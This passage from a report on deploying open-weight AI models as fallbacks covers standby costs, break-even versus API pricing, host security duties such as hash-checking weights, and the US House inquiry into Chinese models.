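Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs about 1,400 GB even at 4 bits per parameter, so it has to run across two such servers. GLM-5.3 has a 217 GB version (Cornelißen, 2026, in *GLM-5.3*), which would fit on two accelerators but leave little memory for conversations.

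A model may fail to run even on a machine with enough memory. The instructions for SGLang, a program that serves models to users, list a minimum of four Nvidia GB300 or eight B200 accelerators for Ergo, both newer than the 141 GB type. When Amazon released Ergo, only a preview version of vLLM, a similar program, could run it. Amazon had also optimized Ergo for its own chips, and TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), was unsure how easily customers could run it elsewhere. A company should therefore test its chosen model on the exact kind of machine it expects to use.

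### Cold, warm and always-on standby

A builder can keep a fallback at one of three levels of readiness. The costs below exclude staff and assume the 4-bit version of Ergo, eight accelerators at an illustrative $4 an hour each, and a 730-hour month.

| Standby | What is ready | Time to recover | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Weights, software and instructions on disk, but no accelerators | A few hours if machines are available, perhaps days if they are not | About $100, for storage and an eight-hour drill every three months |
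| Warm | A server that has the weights on its disk and does other work that can wait | 10 to 30 minutes | $23,360, less the value of the other work |
| Always on | The model in memory, answering a share of normal requests | Seconds | $23,360, less the vendor bills it replaces |

Recovery time is spent moving the file, starting the software and running a short test. Moving 626 GB takes about 83 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second, or about five minutes from a local disk that reads two gigabytes per second.

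Cold standby is risky because an order that stopped every American vendor would send thousands of companies looking for accelerators at once, and those without a reservation might find none. Warm standby avoids this problem if the company has other work for its accelerators that it can interrupt, such as overnight analysis or training small models.

The illustrative risks used for vendors can also put a value on each kind of standby. A customer with two vendors lost both in about 1.25 percent of years. An always-on server that works 98 percent of the time removes nearly all of that risk for about $280,000 a year:

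$280,320 ÷ (0.012475 × 0.98) ≈ $23 million

It pays for itself only if losing every vendor would cost the company more than about $23 million. Cold standby costs about $1,200 a year and, even if it works only half the time, pays for itself if losing every vendor would cost more than about $190,000.

But if a company's ownership put it at unusual risk, such as a 10 percent chance each year of losing all American vendors at once, the always-on server would be worth buying once the potential loss reached about $2.8 million.

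### When self-hosting is cheaper than an API

A company that self-hosts all the time, and not just in emergencies, can compare its costs with a vendor's bill for the same model:

break-even volume = (*H* + *S*) ÷ *P*

Here *H* is the monthly cost of hardware, *S* the monthly cost of staff and other expenses, and *P* the vendor's price per million tokens. The answer is in millions of tokens a month.

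Amazon's cloud service charges $1 for a million tokens of input to Ergo and $3 for a million tokens of output. With three input tokens for every output token, the average price is $1.50. If the server costs $23,360 and the company spends another $15,000 on part of an engineer's time and other expenses:

($23,360 + $15,000) ÷ $1.50 ≈ 25,600 million tokens

The company would need to process 25.6 billion tokens a month to break even. That is about 9,700 tokens a second, day and night, and it would have to check that one server can keep up. The retailer's 20 chats a minute come to about 17.5 billion tokens a month if each chat uses 20,000 in total. Amazon would charge about $26,000 for them, so running its own server would cost the retailer about $12,000 a month more.

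Falling prices make self-hosting less competitive. Mistral roughly halved the price of Large 4 in October, from $1.36 to $0.70 for input and from $4.18 to $2.10 for output. With the same server and staff, the cut would raise the break-even volume from 18.6 to 36.5 billion tokens a month. Amazon also charges only $0.03 per million tokens for input that repeats what the customer recently sent, which lowers costs for applications that reuse long instructions.

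Companies that self-host therefore usually need a reason other than price. *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* (Gupta, 2026) finds that businesses accept higher costs and a weaker model to keep their data. Where the data is processed can matter too. A customer in Frankfurt or Zurich can use Ergo on Amazon's cloud only if it lets Amazon send its requests to data centers anywhere in the world. A hospital that has promised to keep patients' records in Europe would have to run Ergo itself or choose another model.

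### The duties that move to the host

A vendor repairs its servers, watches for abuse and updates its safeguards without the customer noticing. A company that self-hosts has to do this work or pay someone else to.

Security patches come first, since the program that serves the model accepts text from strangers and often connects to company databases. Someone has to follow security notices for that program, the accelerators' drivers and the operating system, and install fixes promptly. If a cold standby's software has sat on a disk for a year, the company should patch it before connecting it to customers.

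Safeguards against misuse are harder to keep current. Developers can do a lot before release. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model had become better at finding software flaws than the company had planned. Moonshot says it reduced the hacking material in Kimi K3.1 Pro's training (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). After release, the developer can only publish a new version and hope that people install it. Mistral has found that Large 4 could make attacks on other people's systems easier, and plans to strengthen its safeguards over the coming months.

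Built-in protection against misuse varies widely between models. In Mistral's tests of harmful hacking requests, Mistral Large 4 refused 97 percent, Kimi K3 94 percent, GLM-5.3 87 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 51 percent. Mistral chose the tests and its own model scored highest, but anyone can repeat them because the weights are public. A host that serves outside users should add its own filter for requests and answers, as Anthropic does with classifiers.

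A company that hosts its own model also has to monitor its use. Unlike a large vendor, it cannot spot an attack spread over hundreds of accounts, but it knows its users and what they normally do. A sudden request for working exploits from an employee at an accounting firm would stand out more to the firm than to a vendor.

The host must also check that it has the right file. People have already put altered copies of Ergo online with the safeguards removed, and anyone who uses one breaks Amazon's license. To avoid downloading such a copy by mistake, an engineer should:

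1. Download the weights from the developer's official account and save the license with them.
2. Compute a hash, a short fingerprint of each file, and compare it with the one the developer published. Changing a single bit changes the fingerprint.
3. Use a file format such as Safetensors, which holds only data, and refuse any extra program code that comes with the download unless someone has reviewed it.
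4. Store a second copy offline and repeat the comparison before each drill.

A matching fingerprint proves that nobody has altered the file since the developer published it, but it doesn't show what the developer trained the model to do. A model could behave well in every test and badly in a rare situation that nobody tried. The host can limit the damage by blocking the server's outgoing internet connections and giving the model only the tools it needs.

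### The dispute over Chinese models

In April 2026, two House committees, on homeland security and on China, opened an inquiry into whether companies should trust a Chinese developer's weights. They used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as examples. In their report, published on November 20, the committees found that Chinese open-weight models were already common in American business (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

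According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, and for summaries of about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer. Both said they chose these models for their low cost, freedom to customize, and performance close to that of the best closed models. They also accepted that no American open-weight model offered the same performance at the same price.

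The chairmen compare these models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen argue that a model is even harder to trace, because people can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They accuse Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models, and warn that Beijing wants to turn cheap technology into lasting dependence.

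Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese models themselves instead of calling a service in China, and Airbnb's servers are in the United States. The committees agree that running models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation, in the parts of the report it reviewed, that Airbnb, DoorDash or Cursor had broken a law.

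Chinese industry experts quoted in the state newspaper Global Times (*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash*, 2026) called the inquiry politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The claim about costs is plausible, since the committees themselves found that price drives adoption. But even if the inquiry is politically driven, that doesn't settle whether the models are safe.

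The comparison with Huawei works well for tracing but less well for removal, because replacing a model doesn't require physical work on cell towers. A company with an inventory of its models, a gateway and a set of tests could replace many of them with much less work, though a model it has trained further on its own data, like Airbnb's, takes longer. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model could take six months, but that model was part of a larger system, and the company said it could switch away from most of the others.

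The chairmen also think new Chinese licenses that require some large users to negotiate separate terms are a sign of growing dependence. Amazon and Mistral set similar conditions, so such requirements are better evidence of how developers make money from open-weight models than of a Chinese strategy.

The committees' warning about hacking is serious but does little to support a ban on ordinary business use. They cite an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open-weight model can build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April. They add that anyone can remove such a model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. A criminal can do this whether or not Airbnb uses Qwen to summarize support calls. Hidden behavior in a model is a better reason for caution, especially where the model can change records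 or control equipment.

Eleven days after the report, Amazon released Ergo, which gave American companies a much stronger domestic option. Ergo cost $1.41 per task in Amazon's software tests, compared with $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Kimi scores higher on most of the public tests, and Cornelißen sees no compelling reason for companies that already run Kimi, GLM or DeepSeek to switch. Ergo is also far too large to replace a small model that a company runs on one or two accelerators. Companies with federal customers have a stronger reason to choose Ergo, because they could otherwise have to remove a Chinese model at short notice.

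### Choosing a design

The right design depends on how long the application can be down, how difficult its work is, and where its data may go.

| Application | Design | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Internal drafting tool or nightly report | One vendor, with a second model from the same vendor | A day without it does little harm |
| Customer support or a coding assistant for paying customers | Two vendors behind a gateway | Most losses affect one model or one vendor |
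| Agent for very long programming or research projects | Two vendors of closed models, and a plan to pause | Open models fail too many of these tasks |
| Essential service that open models can handle, such as sorting urgent messages | Two vendors and a warm self-hosted fallback | A shared order could stop both vendors |
| Product of a company whose owners or location may lead American vendors to exclude it | Full self-hosting on its own machines, or an always-on fallback | Several vendors may refuse it for the same reason |
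| Records that may not leave the company's own systems | Full self-hosting | No outside vendor may see the data |
| Very large, steady volume of simple requests | Full self-hosting if the volume is above break-even, with a vendor as fallback | The server is busy enough to pay for itself |

One company may need several of these designs. The retailer could keep its nightly report with one vendor and use two vendors for chats and refunds. For a few dollars a month, it could also keep a smaller open model on disk, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, which is under the permissive MIT license according to its model card, *GLM-5.3-Flash*. In an emergency, that model could answer common questions while refunds waited for a person.
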